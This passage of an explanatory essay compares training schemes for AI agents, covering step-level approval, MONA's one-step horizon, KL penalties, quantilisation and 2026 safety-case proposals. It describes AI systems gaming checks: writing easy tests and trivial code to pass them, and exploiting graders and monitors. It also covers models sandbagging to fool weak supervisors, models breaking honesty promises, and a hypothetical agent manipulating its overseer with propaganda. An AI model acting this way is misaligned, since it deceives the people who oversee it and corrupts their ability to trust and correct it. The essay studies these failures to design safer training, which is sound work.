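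All the models in the table began by imitating human solutions. The first column of figures is for a single answer. In the other two, a reward model helped choose among 96 answers:

| Further training | Wrong answer, one attempt | Wrong answer, 96 attempts | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Check of the final answer | 35.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| Reward model picks whole solutions | 31.2% | 12.7% | 3.4% |
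| Reward model picks one step at a time | 34.4% | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With 96 attempts, picking one step at a time was almost as accurate as picking whole solutions. With one attempt, it was 3.2 percentage points less accurate. With 1,319 test problems, chance alone could easily produce a gap of a point or two, and even the larger difference is weak evidence.

The two reward models also learned from different amounts of data. The step-level model learned from 1,560 annotated solutions, while the outcome-trained model learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,000 problems. The step-level model's annotators could see the reference solution and everything the language model wrote after each step, and the model itself started from the outcome-trained model's parameters, so it had more help from outcomes than an approval method should have.

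Training on outcomes alone led to more errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. A model that saw only five worked examples and was then trained on final answers was wrong 23.5% of the time, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. Both figures come from a majority vote among 96 answers. But 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of the imitating model's. Annotators often disagreed about which steps were wrong, so these last two figures are rough.

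Uesato and colleagues warn that outcome training looks safer in mathematics than it would elsewhere, because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. The predictions of their outcome-trained reward model matched the human step labels more often (85%) than the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). In other tasks, bad behaviour can improve the result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

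The following year, step feedback showed a clearer advantage. For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. A reward model trained on these labels scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each of its steps was correct. When it was used to choose among many solutions generated by a model based on GPT-4, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 more recent exam questions, it picked correctly 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

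Because the two large reward models had learned from different sets of solutions, Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller ones on identical solutions, using the large step-level model to supply the labels. Step feedback gave better results than outcome feedback at every amount of data. They argue that this explains the earlier near-tie, because a little step feedback works about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback does better only when there is more of it.

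But they never used reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions. They measured how well a reward model can choose a finished solution, so there is no optimisation horizon to measure. The labellers also knew the correct final answers, though not the reference solutions.

The 78.2% is also out of date. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero, which was trained on final answers without human-written solutions, scored 95.9% on the same 500 problems (MATH-500). R1-Zero started from a much newer language model, so the difference doesn't measure the advantage of outcome training. But its score does show that a developer with a reliable way to check answers can reach very high accuracy without labelling any steps.

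### Why step rewards fell out of favour

DeepSeek-AI also tried step-level reward models while developing R1 and gave them up. It had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and judging whether a step was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and human labels were too expensive at scale. It also found that using a learned reward model inevitably led to reward hacking, and that retraining the model took more computing power and complicated the process. It still considered such models useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computing power in large-scale reinforcement learning.

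Steps are just as hard to define and judge in approval training. The objection about hacking applies less directly, because part of the problem can come from adding up step rewards. Cheng and colleagues found this when their models learned to think without solving. With k = 1, a model can still exploit the rating of a single step, but an early step gets no credit for high-scoring steps that follow. DeepSeek-AI published no measurements for this failed attempt and said the failure didn't mean the approach couldn't work.

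A theoretical result gives another reason to doubt that step feedback is necessary. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) consider a set of episodes for which only the total reward is recorded. They fit a reward to every possible step so that the rewards in each episode add up as closely as possible to its recorded total. A learning algorithm can then use these rewards as if someone had scored each step.

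Let J(π) be the true expected return of a new policy π, and Ĵ(π) the return predicted from the fitted rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, and leaving out a constant factor,

$$|\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

H is the number of steps in an episode, and |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be correct. C measures how well the record covers the new policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes that action in that state to how often the recorded agent did.

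Jia and colleagues prove that the bound can depend on the ratio for single steps. Researchers had expected it to depend on the ratio for whole episodes, which can be enormous. Suppose the recorded agent took the right action half the time at each of ten steps, and the new policy always takes it. If the actions don't affect which states come up, each right action is twice as common under the new policy, but the full sequence of ten is 1,024 times as common. Because the single-step ratio is enough, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H.

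Those factors can still be large. To keep the bound the same, n has to grow with the cube of H, so going from 10 steps to 100 would take 1,000 times as many episodes. The bound is an upper limit, and a real task may need far fewer. It also gives no guarantee for a strategy that the recorded agent never tried, because C is then infinite. The agent has to explore to discover such strategies.

The theorem doesn't measure what a short horizon gives up either, because in both cases the algorithm can maximise the return over all H steps. Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any policy, even a poor one, can serve as a step reward that leads to the best policy. This works because the advantages in an episode add up, on average, to the new policy's improvement over the old one. In the Go example, the expert's −8 and +18 add up to the true gain of 10 percentage points. An agent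 with the full horizon could therefore learn the surprising move from her ratings, although she misjudged it, whereas an agent with k = 1 counts only the −8.

### Step rewards in longer agent tasks

Researchers now often test step rewards on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) compares several training methods on both, allowing up to 50 turns in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. PPO, RLOO and GRPO learn from the result of the whole attempt. GiGPO also compares steps taken from the same situation in different attempts, and scores them by what happened afterwards. All four therefore use later results to train earlier actions.

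The same is true of many step rewards for agents. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than that of a line of mathematics, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes. *PGPO* (2026) notes that in ALFWorld it often takes several more steps to find out whether an action was right.

Such methods can improve an agent, as Jung and colleagues found when they added a bonus for decisive stretches of an attempt. But that bonus depends on how often the agent goes on to succeed, so an agent trained on one-step approval wouldn't get it.

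An agent can receive frequent rewards and still be trained to look many turns ahead. *VETTA* (2026) trains two agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The first receives a reward of 10 for finishing. The second receives the same reward, but also gains 1 when a box reaches a target, loses 1 when a box leaves one, and loses 0.1 per step. For both agents, each later turn counts for 5% less than the one before, so finishing 20 turns from now still adds about 3.6 to the value of the present move.

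That matters when the player has to push a box off its target to let another through. The detailed reward for this move alone is −1.1, so training with k = 1 and no approval would discourage it. An agent that counts later rewards can learn that the move leads to finishing the puzzle. An overseer who understood the puzzle could also offset the penalty by approving of the move.

Finer credit doesn't always help, even with a full horizon. In mathematics, *DeepSearch* (2025) compared coarse scores with separate scores for each point in a search over solutions. The separate scores raised the average over six benchmarks only from 61.38 to 61.85, and results on three of the six fell slightly.

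To measure the cost of a short horizon in ALFWorld, a designer could train three agents on the same number of attempts. The first would learn only from final success. The second would also get an overseer's rating of each action, given before the environment responds, and would carry every reward back over the whole episode. The third would get the same ratings and rewards, but with k = 1. The difference between the first two would measure the value of the ratings, and the difference between the last two would measure the cost of the short horizon. Repeating the experiment with a deliberately faulty check would measure the short horizon's benefit.

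### Imitating a stronger model

Imitation can lose less capability than its horizon suggests, provided a stronger demonstrator exists. DeepSeek-AI trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, in two ways. One copy went through more than 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning, and the other learned to reproduce answers from a set of 800,000 examples generated with R1:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Imitating R1 |
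|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The imitator did better on every test, but it learned from R1, a far larger model that got its ability partly from outcome training. The comparison doesn't count that training, and imitation alone gives no way to train a better R1. DeepSeek-AI concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. The tests also consist of single questions, so they don't measure how well an imitator would recover from its own mistakes on a task with hundreds of steps.

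### Which tasks lose the most

A designer can roughly estimate the loss before training anything with a short horizon. They take successful attempts by an outcome-trained agent, on tasks where success can be checked reliably, and pick out the steps that made the difference. The overseer then compares each of these steps with a more ordinary alternative, without seeing what followed. If an attempt depends on five such steps and the overseer prefers each one to its alternative 90% of the time, they will favour all five in about 59% of attempts, assuming their mistakes are independent. At 99%, the figure is about 95%. The estimate is rough because an agent may find another route to the same result, but a low figure suggests that training by approval would remove much of what outcome training found.

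The loss of capability should be largest where success depends on a strategy that experts don't recognise and a program can reliably check the result. Go is the clearest case. Uesato and colleagues mention computer chip layout, where a developer can train on measurements such as power consumption and chip area but would need detailed expert knowledge to rate each design decision. If those measurements are sound and cover everything the developer cares about, a short horizon gives up useful discoveries for little gain in safety.

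An agent trained on school mathematics should lose much less capability under a short horizon, because a person can follow each step. It also has less to gain from one while the answer key is out of its reach. A short horizon makes most sense where the overseer judges individual steps well but the final score is a poor measure, as in MONA's coding task. If the overseer can't judge the steps either, changing the horizon won't produce a trustworthy agent, and the designer has to improve the score or the overseer first.

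## Checking whether the trained agent is short-sighted

A designer who trains with k = 1 knows that later rewards didn't reinforce earlier actions, but this doesn't show whether the finished agent plans for later rewards.

On the podcast AXRP (2025), Filan gave the usual reason for expecting a short-sighted agent, which is that training never reinforces the early investments that tampering requires, so the agent won't make them in future. The claim about training follows from Theorem 3.1, on what MONA gives an agent an incentive to control. The prediction that the agent won't make these investments also assumes that it had no tendency to make them before this training and didn't acquire one some other way.

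Farquhar and colleagues don't always distinguish between the two claims. They describe a MONA agent as one that doesn't "care" about the returns from its future actions. They are more accurate elsewhere, when they warn that removing the incentive for multi-step hacks doesn't guarantee that the agent won't use them.

### How one-step training can leave a far-sighted agent

Suppose that in the coding task a model already writes easy tests in 5% of episodes, and the overseer rates easy and thorough tests equally. With k = 1, training neither raises nor lowers that rate. But a program that always returns zero passes the easy tests, so training reinforces writing that program after easy tests. The agent ends up completing the hack in about 5% of episodes, even though the score for the code never reinforced the easy tests. If the overseer rated easy tests even slightly lower, enough training would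 make them rare.

A language model already has many such tendencies before this training starts, because its earlier training text describes cheating and planning, and its developers may have trained it to have a particular character. In MONA's loan experiment, the model still seemed to avoid mentioning nationality even though the training accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

The agent also uses the same weights for every step. An update that makes it more likely to write code to satisfy weak tests may strengthen a general habit of looking for whatever will pass, and that habit could affect how it writes tests. Such habits can spread widely, as they did in Qi and colleagues' Hacker-Opus, although its training wasn't limited to one step. In the MONA coding experiment, any such spread was too weak to bring back the easy-test trick.

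Training on a one-step signal can even teach an agent foresight directly. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. If an overseer rates actions by their effect ten steps later, an agent that can work out those effects will get better ratings than one that can't.

### Ngo's argument against one-step training

In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued that one-step training makes agents much less capable without clearly making them safer. The overseer has to foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use, which for AlphaGo would have meant understanding the value of each move in advance.

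Ngo then asked what the designer gets in return. Let Q*(s, a) be the highest return an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to take the action with the highest Q*. If the overseer's approval equals Q*, one-step training does the same. Reasoning about distant consequences helps an agent equally in both cases, so Ngo saw no reason to expect the short horizon to produce a short-sighted agent.

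In the coding task, for example, an overseer who rated each set of tests by the total return it led to would teach the agent the easy-test trick with k = 1.

Ngo also showed that for any approval function M, there is a reward that makes ordinary reinforcement learning favour the same actions:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

Suppose the overseer rates thorough tests 0.9 and easy tests 0.5, and would rate the best code that could follow 0.7 after thorough tests and 1.0 after easy ones. With γ = 1, the equivalent reward is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for thorough tests and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 for easy ones. Adding the rating of the code gives totals of 0.9 and 0.5, so an agent with the full horizon also chooses thorough tests. The equivalent reward subtracts the code's rating in advance, which cancels the benefit of the higher score that easy tests bring later.

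The equivalence is less damaging than it sounds, because a designer can calculate that reward only after obtaining the approval. Ngo granted that a direct conversion would make training harder, since the agent would have to work out which actions deserved credit. He thought the conversion would help only if the overseer could correct her earlier ratings once she knew the results, as when someone judges a speech after seeing how the audience reacted.

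The equivalence fails if the agent can tamper with the training process. Ngo accepted that ordinary training would then teach an agent to seek out the steps where it could raise its own score, while one-step training mostly wouldn't. But he thought an agent was very unlikely to discover tampering by random exploration. It would tamper only if it already intended to, so designers should worry about where the intention came from.

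Later evidence counts against part of this. Language-model agents don't explore at random, and many have already learned what a test file or a grader is. Hacker-Opus began making unauthorised attacks only after training on hackable tasks, so rewarding hacks can evidently help create the intention.

Ngo's last argument was that an overseer good enough to train a highly capable agent would be open to manipulation at any horizon. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. If she predicts it in enough detail, the propaganda may sway her into rating the first paragraph too highly. If she can't predict in that much detail, she also can't judge plans that depend on such details, such as making particular nuts and bolts for a rocket months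 before anyone assembles it.

### Small errors in approval and in reward

Rohin Shah replied at the time that one-step training was useful even though it probably wouldn't produce a short-sighted agent. He thought its main benefit was that small errors in approval are unlikely to make a catastrophic action look best, whereas small errors in a long-run reward can.

His example was a boat-racing agent that went round in circles instead of finishing the race. Suppose finishing is worth 10 points and each circle wrongly earns 0.1. An agent with a long horizon can circle 200 times and earn 20 points. A short-sighted agent trained on an overseer's approval of each move can't accumulate errors this way. If the overseer overrates a turn by 0.1, the agent makes that turn only when the better move is less than 0.1 better. A person watching the boat would also disapprove of the circling.

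Ngo answered that a person who noticed the circling could also lower the reward. Shah largely agreed, but thought people find it easier to say whether an action is sensible than to assign rewards. They disagreed about whether people can judge actions without predicting the results. Shah thought people often rely on habits and rules of thumb, and he expected overseers to have enough help from AI to stay ahead of the agents they trained. Ngo doubted that approval of this kind could train an agent to find new strategies.

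One reader argued that a dangerous plan would need many separate ratings to be wrong at once. If the overseer had a 10% chance of wrongly approving each of ten steps, and the errors were independent, she would approve the whole plan once in ten billion attempts. Ngo replied that the errors wouldn't be independent, because she would judge every step by the same expected result. If she were wrong about what the plan would lead to, she might approve all ten.

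Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, agreed with Ngo that the form of the training determines very little about how the agent behaves. A designer can take the values learned by a far-sighted agent and train a second agent on them one step at a time. The second agent then learns the same behaviour, including any preparations for fooling the overseer.

Demski proposed testing a definition of short-sighted training by whether it supports Shah's claim. In training that meets the definition, a small error in the feedback should be unlikely to cause a huge error in the outcome. His example was an agent that imitates a large group of people who consult one another. Separate random errors in their answers would do limited harm, but a wrong conclusion about human values that spread through the group would distort many answers. Training on those answers would fail the test even with k = 0. Demski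 said he didn't know how to turn the test into a definition.

### How far MONA answers Ngo

In 2020, Shah was willing to let the overseer watch a whole episode before rating each action. Ngo objected that an agent could then spend several steps convincing the overseer that the final state was wonderful, and the overseer would overrate each of those steps. MONA's rule against using outcomes in approval prevents this. It also prevents a designer from copying a far-sighted agent's values into the ratings when those values came from observed results.

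But the rule still allows a correct prediction of what a hack will earn. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can find an optimal policy when approval equals the value function of the best policy, which is Ngo's case. "Best" here means earning the most measured reward, so if the highest-scoring policy is a hack, MONA learns the hack. MONA's safety therefore depends on the overseer failing to foresee the hack's reward or refusing to count it.

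An overseer who follows the rule is also harder to manipulate with Ngo's novel. She rates the first paragraph before reading the later ones, so the propaganda can sway her only if she imagines it herself. An editor can usually tell whether an opening gives a story room to develop without imagining the later chapters word for word. The rocket parts are harder to judge because their value may depend on details she can't foresee, so the agent loses capability there, as Ngo said it would.

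MONA answers Ngo's safety objection fairly well when the overseer can recognise good steps without predicting every later one. It doesn't answer his point about the agent's own reasoning, on which Shah had already agreed with him.

### When selection looks further ahead than training

A designer can also bring back long-range incentives without changing the one-step training at all. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

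| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the present step but reduces the next step's reward by 1, so a short-sighted agent should defect. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5.

Agents trained by REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly adjusts the learners' settings. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each learner still trained only on its present reward. Shorter intervals made cooperation more common.

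Selection had this effect partly because it measured results over a longer period than the training did. But the effect also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step earlier, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when selection measures its reward.

This correlation can keep an agent from acting short-sightedly even without any selection. The researchers also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, again with a discount factor of zero. In three of five runs, the agent went on cooperating 80–90% of the time. Its estimates for each action came largely from periods when it was repeating that action. Repeated cooperation earns 0 and repeated defection −0.5, so cooperating could look about as good as defecting. Setting the discount factor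 to zero therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, even in a game with two actions.

In a simulated news service, population-based training made recommendations more accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among learners with accuracy above about 60%, so a test on less accurate learners could have missed it.

As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's investments benefited another. This brought cooperation in the game down to nearly its original level in most settings, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. The remedy didn't work well in the news simulation.

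Developers of language-model agents also select among versions, for example when they keep the one with the best final score. Selecting once has a much weaker effect than repeatedly copying the best performers, but it still lets outcomes influence which version they keep.

### Imitators and approval-seekers may learn different goals

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines short-sightedness by how a model chooses its output. A short-sighted model compares possible outputs with a fixed standard, such as what a certain person would say. A far-sighted model chooses an output for its consequences. By this definition, an imitator could be far-sighted, for example by oversimplifying its answers to make the person using them easier to predict.

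Hubinger compares two versions of amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the next model learns from the result. The next model imitates the assisted person's answers in one version and tries to win that person's approval in the other. Both use a one-step training signal, so both could produce a short-sighted model. But imitation rewards only resemblance to the person's answers, while approval directly rewards fooling the person. Hubinger thinks this could make a model trained for approval more prone to deceive, hide facts or disguise its own workings.

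This suggests that k = 0 and k = 1 may differ more in the goals they encourage than one extra step implies. Hubinger also gives a reason to expect the opposite. A model trained for approval might give the overseer more useful information, making her better at catching deception. The comparison rests on argument rather than experiment. In the discussion of Ngo's post, one participant asked why training would select a model that tries to match a person over one that adopts the person's goal. Cohen and Hutter's later argument about planners inside imitators is related but doesn't settle this question.

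### Tests for long-range planning

The designer can look for planning by adapting the nationality test from the loan task, which changed one fact that the agent should have ignored. In the coding task, the designer could tell the agent in half the runs that its own tests will score its code, and in the other half that hidden tests will. A good overseer would want thorough tests either way. If the agent writes easier tests when they will score its code, it is preparing for the later reward. Detecting a rise in easy tests from 5% to 10% would take about 430 runs of each version. If the rates don't differ, the agent may still have plans that depend on some other fact, or it may have recognised the test.

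The designer should also record how often the agent tries the first step of a known hack during training. Farquhar and colleagues checked for such attempts in their experiments. If attempts become rarer, training is discouraging them. If they stay at the same rate, the agent may have kept an old habit. If they increase, something is rewarding that first step. If there are none, the agent may not have found the hack. Even after 1,000 tasks without an attempt, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 attempts in a million tasks.

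An agent may fail to pursue a reward only because it lacks the skill, so Krueger and colleagues recommend tests simple enough that any agent with an incentive to pursue the reward should learn to do so. Before training a large model, a designer could run the whole training procedure, including selection, on the two-action game from their paper. Failing this test would be a strong warning, but passing it would be weaker evidence, because moving learners between environments worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

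Longer episodes can reveal plans that don't fit into the training episodes. MONA's two-step language-model tasks couldn't reveal a hack that needs three steps. If an agent trained on 20-step tasks is tested on 100-step tasks, the designer can plant an opportunity at step 10 that benefits the agent only at step 60. An agent that takes it either learned to plan beyond its training episodes or could already do so before this training. Worse performance on long tasks is little evidence about the agent's goals, because its errors may be compounding.

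Finally, the designer should list every choice that depended on a final score, including the learning rate, the stopping point and which runs to discard. Farquhar and colleagues chose their training settings so that both methods worked, though they didn't tune them to a particular measure. To see whether selection is restoring a long-range incentive, the designer can keep the rejected versions and compare them with the chosen one. If the chosen version prepares hacks more often, and repeating the process with new runs gives the same result, the designer should stop using the final score to decide which version to keep.

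## Combining the methods and adding other limits

Developers usually train a language model by imitation, approval and outcomes in turn. They can also add limits unrelated to how far ahead the training looks.

### The order of the stages

A language model first learns to predict text and then to reproduce good answers, and both stages are imitation. Developers usually train it next on approval of single replies, as in RLHF. Outcome training on mathematics, programming and long agent tasks often comes last. Developers vary this order and repeat stages. DeepSeek-AI, for example, used preference rewards for general helpfulness only near the end of R1's training.

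Imitation comes early because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the agent already does at least occasionally. Using imitation before reinforcement learning can also help when the supervisor is weak. Ryd and colleagues (2026) worked with models that deliberately underperformed. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, reinforcement learning alone mostly taught the models to fool a weak supervisor, while imitation followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99% of their full performance. The method was much less effective when a model could distinguish training from real use.

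Every training stage changes the same weights, and outcome training doesn't reward the model for keeping what it learned earlier. If approval has made a cheat rare, outcome training can make it common again. A model that cheated once in 10,000 attempts would cheat about 530 times in a run as long as R1-Zero's, and training would strongly reinforce each cheat that passed while the honest attempts in its group failed. Approval of single replies also gives a model little practice in the situations an agent meets after 200 tool calls, so it may have few good habits to preserve in those situations.

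Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that OpenAI's o3 favoured its grader more as a long stage of outcome training went on. They also tested the model's honesty, using two copies each of an early and a late version. One copy learned from invented documents that its grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. The two copies of the early version behaved similarly, but the late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Neither version had yet had safety training, so the experiment doesn't show that outcome training undoes it.

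In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one reader tentatively concluded that safety training can undo or mask a model's drive for reward and that further reinforcement learning probably restores it. Another participant agreed and was sure that safety training didn't remove the drive completely, but both were giving impressions rather than measurements.

A developer can also train for good behaviour during the last stage of training instead of before it. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* that the researchers mixed a small share of conversations testing traits such as truthfulness into ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, covering areas such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. This is encouraging, but Højmark and colleagues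 warn that a model that optimises mainly for what its grader rewards may also do well on such tests.

### Penalising distance from an imitator

Besides limiting which later rewards count, a designer can limit how far the agent moves from a trusted policy. This matters when the reward is flawed. In a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, as a model optimised a flawed reward and moved further from its starting point, the true reward first rose and then fell.

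The usual limit is a KL penalty. The designer picks a reference policy π_ref, often the model as it was after imitation, and trains the agent to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

R is the measured reward, x is an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is the one used in on-policy distillation, and it grows when the agent favours answers that the reference rarely gives. For a single answer, the best policy is

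$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The agent therefore imitates the reference, but with probabilities reweighted towards high reward. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) compares this to Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. An answer that the reference would never give still has zero probability, however high its reward.

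Suppose an imitator cheats in 1% of episodes, and the reward is 1 for honest work and 2 for cheating. With a penalty weight of β = 1, the best policy cheats in 2.7% of episodes. With β = 0.2 it cheats in 60%, and with β = 0.1 in more than 99%. The penalty helps only if it is strong compared with what the agent gains by cheating, and a penalty that strong also holds back legitimate improvement.

On a task with many steps, the same formula applies to each action, but the action's long-run value replaces R. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives this value as the present reward plus the best value obtainable from the next state, so a reward 50 steps away can still influence the present action. The KL penalty restrains the agent without shortening its horizon. A designer can keep the penalty and also shorten the horizon by replacing the long-run value with MONA's one-step score. The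 short horizon would remove the incentive for multi-step hacks, and the penalty would restrain single-step hacks, such as misleading the overseer, as long as the reference rarely used them.

### Sampling from the best tenth

Quantilisation sets a firmer limit. The agent samples from the best fraction q of the plans a human-like policy would produce, instead of looking for the highest-scoring plan. With q = 0.1, it could draw 100 plans from an imitator, score them, and pick one at random from the top ten.

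No plan can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the human-like policy. If c(x) is the harm that plan x causes, and harm is never negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(x)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human-like}}[c(x)]$$

With q = 0.1, expected harm can rise at most tenfold, regardless of the kind of harm or how wrong the score is. The imitator that cheated in 1% of episodes would cheat in at most 10%.

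A KL limit gives no such guarantee for rare events, because the divergence is an average over everything the agent does, and a large increase in one rare outcome can fit within the limit. The divergence between the best tenth and the original policy is log 10, or about 2.3. If the imitator causes a disaster once in a million episodes, and that disaster earns a very high measured reward, an agent allowed a divergence of 2.3 could cause it in about 20% of episodes, compared with at most one in 100,000 for the quantiliser.

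The same ceiling applies to successes. If the human-like policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the quantiliser solves it at most once in 100, so a designer who wants strategies that people almost never find will get little from this method. The ceiling applies to each sample separately. If the agent samples every action from the best tenth, a harmful sequence of three actions can become up to 1,000 times as likely. The designer should therefore have the agent sample whole plans.

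### When the imitator is uncertain

Both limits depend on the human-like policy, which in practice is a model trained to imitate people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty towards such a model can fail even if the people it imitates would never do anything dangerous.

KL divergence depends on direction, which is part of the problem. Imitation training makes the imitator give a reasonable probability to whatever the person does, but the imitator may also give a little probability to things the person would never do. If it does, an agent that behaves exactly like the imitator receives no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

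Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of its data and gives shorter ones more weight. One explanation is that the demonstrator always behaves like a careful person. A slightly longer one is that the demonstrator does so until some event E happens, and then does whatever earns the most reward. The two explanations predict the same behaviour until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can favour one over the other.

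The imitator must therefore give some weight to the second explanation. That weight depends on Δ, the length in bits of the extra instructions that describe E and the search for reward. If Δ is 20, the second explanation has about a millionth of the weight of the first, so an imitator acting alone would almost never behave as the second explanation predicts. But once E has happened, a reward-seeking agent can choose that behaviour every time, and its total divergence from the imitator over the rest of its run is only about Δ bits.

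More demonstrations help very little. They rule out events that have already happened, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unfamiliar road conditions after training on enormous datasets.

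No real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator, so they also trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for departing from Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained to predict text. Mixtral did not assign very low probability to simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and as evidence that the theory may matter in practice.

Their remedy is an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. It would not have to guess what a person might do in a new situation, so the agent would have less to exploit. They couldn't test this, because the method needs an approximation that nobody yet has. Quantilisation would suffer less from the original problem, since with q = 0.1 it could raise a one-in-a-million probability to at most one in 100,000. But it could still make an imitator's ordinary bad habits frequent.

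### OpenAI's proposals after the Hugging Face attack

Another approach is to keep the full horizon and make cheating harder or less rewarding. OpenAI took this approach in its first guidelines after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. OpenAI hopes this documentation will eventually amount to safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments like those used in aviation.

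According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommended that developers clean their training environments, using AI agents and manual checks, and adjust their graders to penalise attempts to exploit the environment. It said that automatic graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model might learn to evade the monitors that read it. A monitor can still read the reasoning and raise an alarm, provided its verdict doesn't feed back into the reward. OpenAI also recommended storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and pausing a run automatically when a monitor detects serious misbehaviour.

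*Steering RL Training* compared penalising suspected hacks with screening, which removes them from the training data. Penalties reduced reward hacking more, whatever the accuracy of the monitor that flagged the hacks. But when the monitor was less accurate, penalties also harmed coding performance more. If the monitor wrongly flags an honest attempt, screening only discards it, while a penalty teaches the agent not to repeat it. In some runs the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

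OpenAI returned to the subject on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It said it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It also recommended training frontier models without live internet access, because it couldn't yet rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm.

The Indian Express's account of the September guidelines doesn't mention MONA or a shorter horizon. Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in research experiments at Google DeepMind, but in 2025 they advised developers not to use it on current systems. A laboratory could be using one-step training without announcing it, so the September guidelines are weak evidence about what companies do.

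### Rewarding how the agent got the answer

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, published a different approach in November. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use signals from inside the network to penalise the way a model reaches its answer. They train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity and scores how strongly a concept such as cheating is present. Training then minimises

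$$L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\rho(z_t)\right]$$

L_task is the ordinary training loss, z_t is the probe's score at step t, and ρ turns that score into a cost. In reinforcement learning, this amounts to subtracting the cost from the reward. The penalty for one step counts against the whole attempt, so the method changes what the reward measures but keeps the long horizon.

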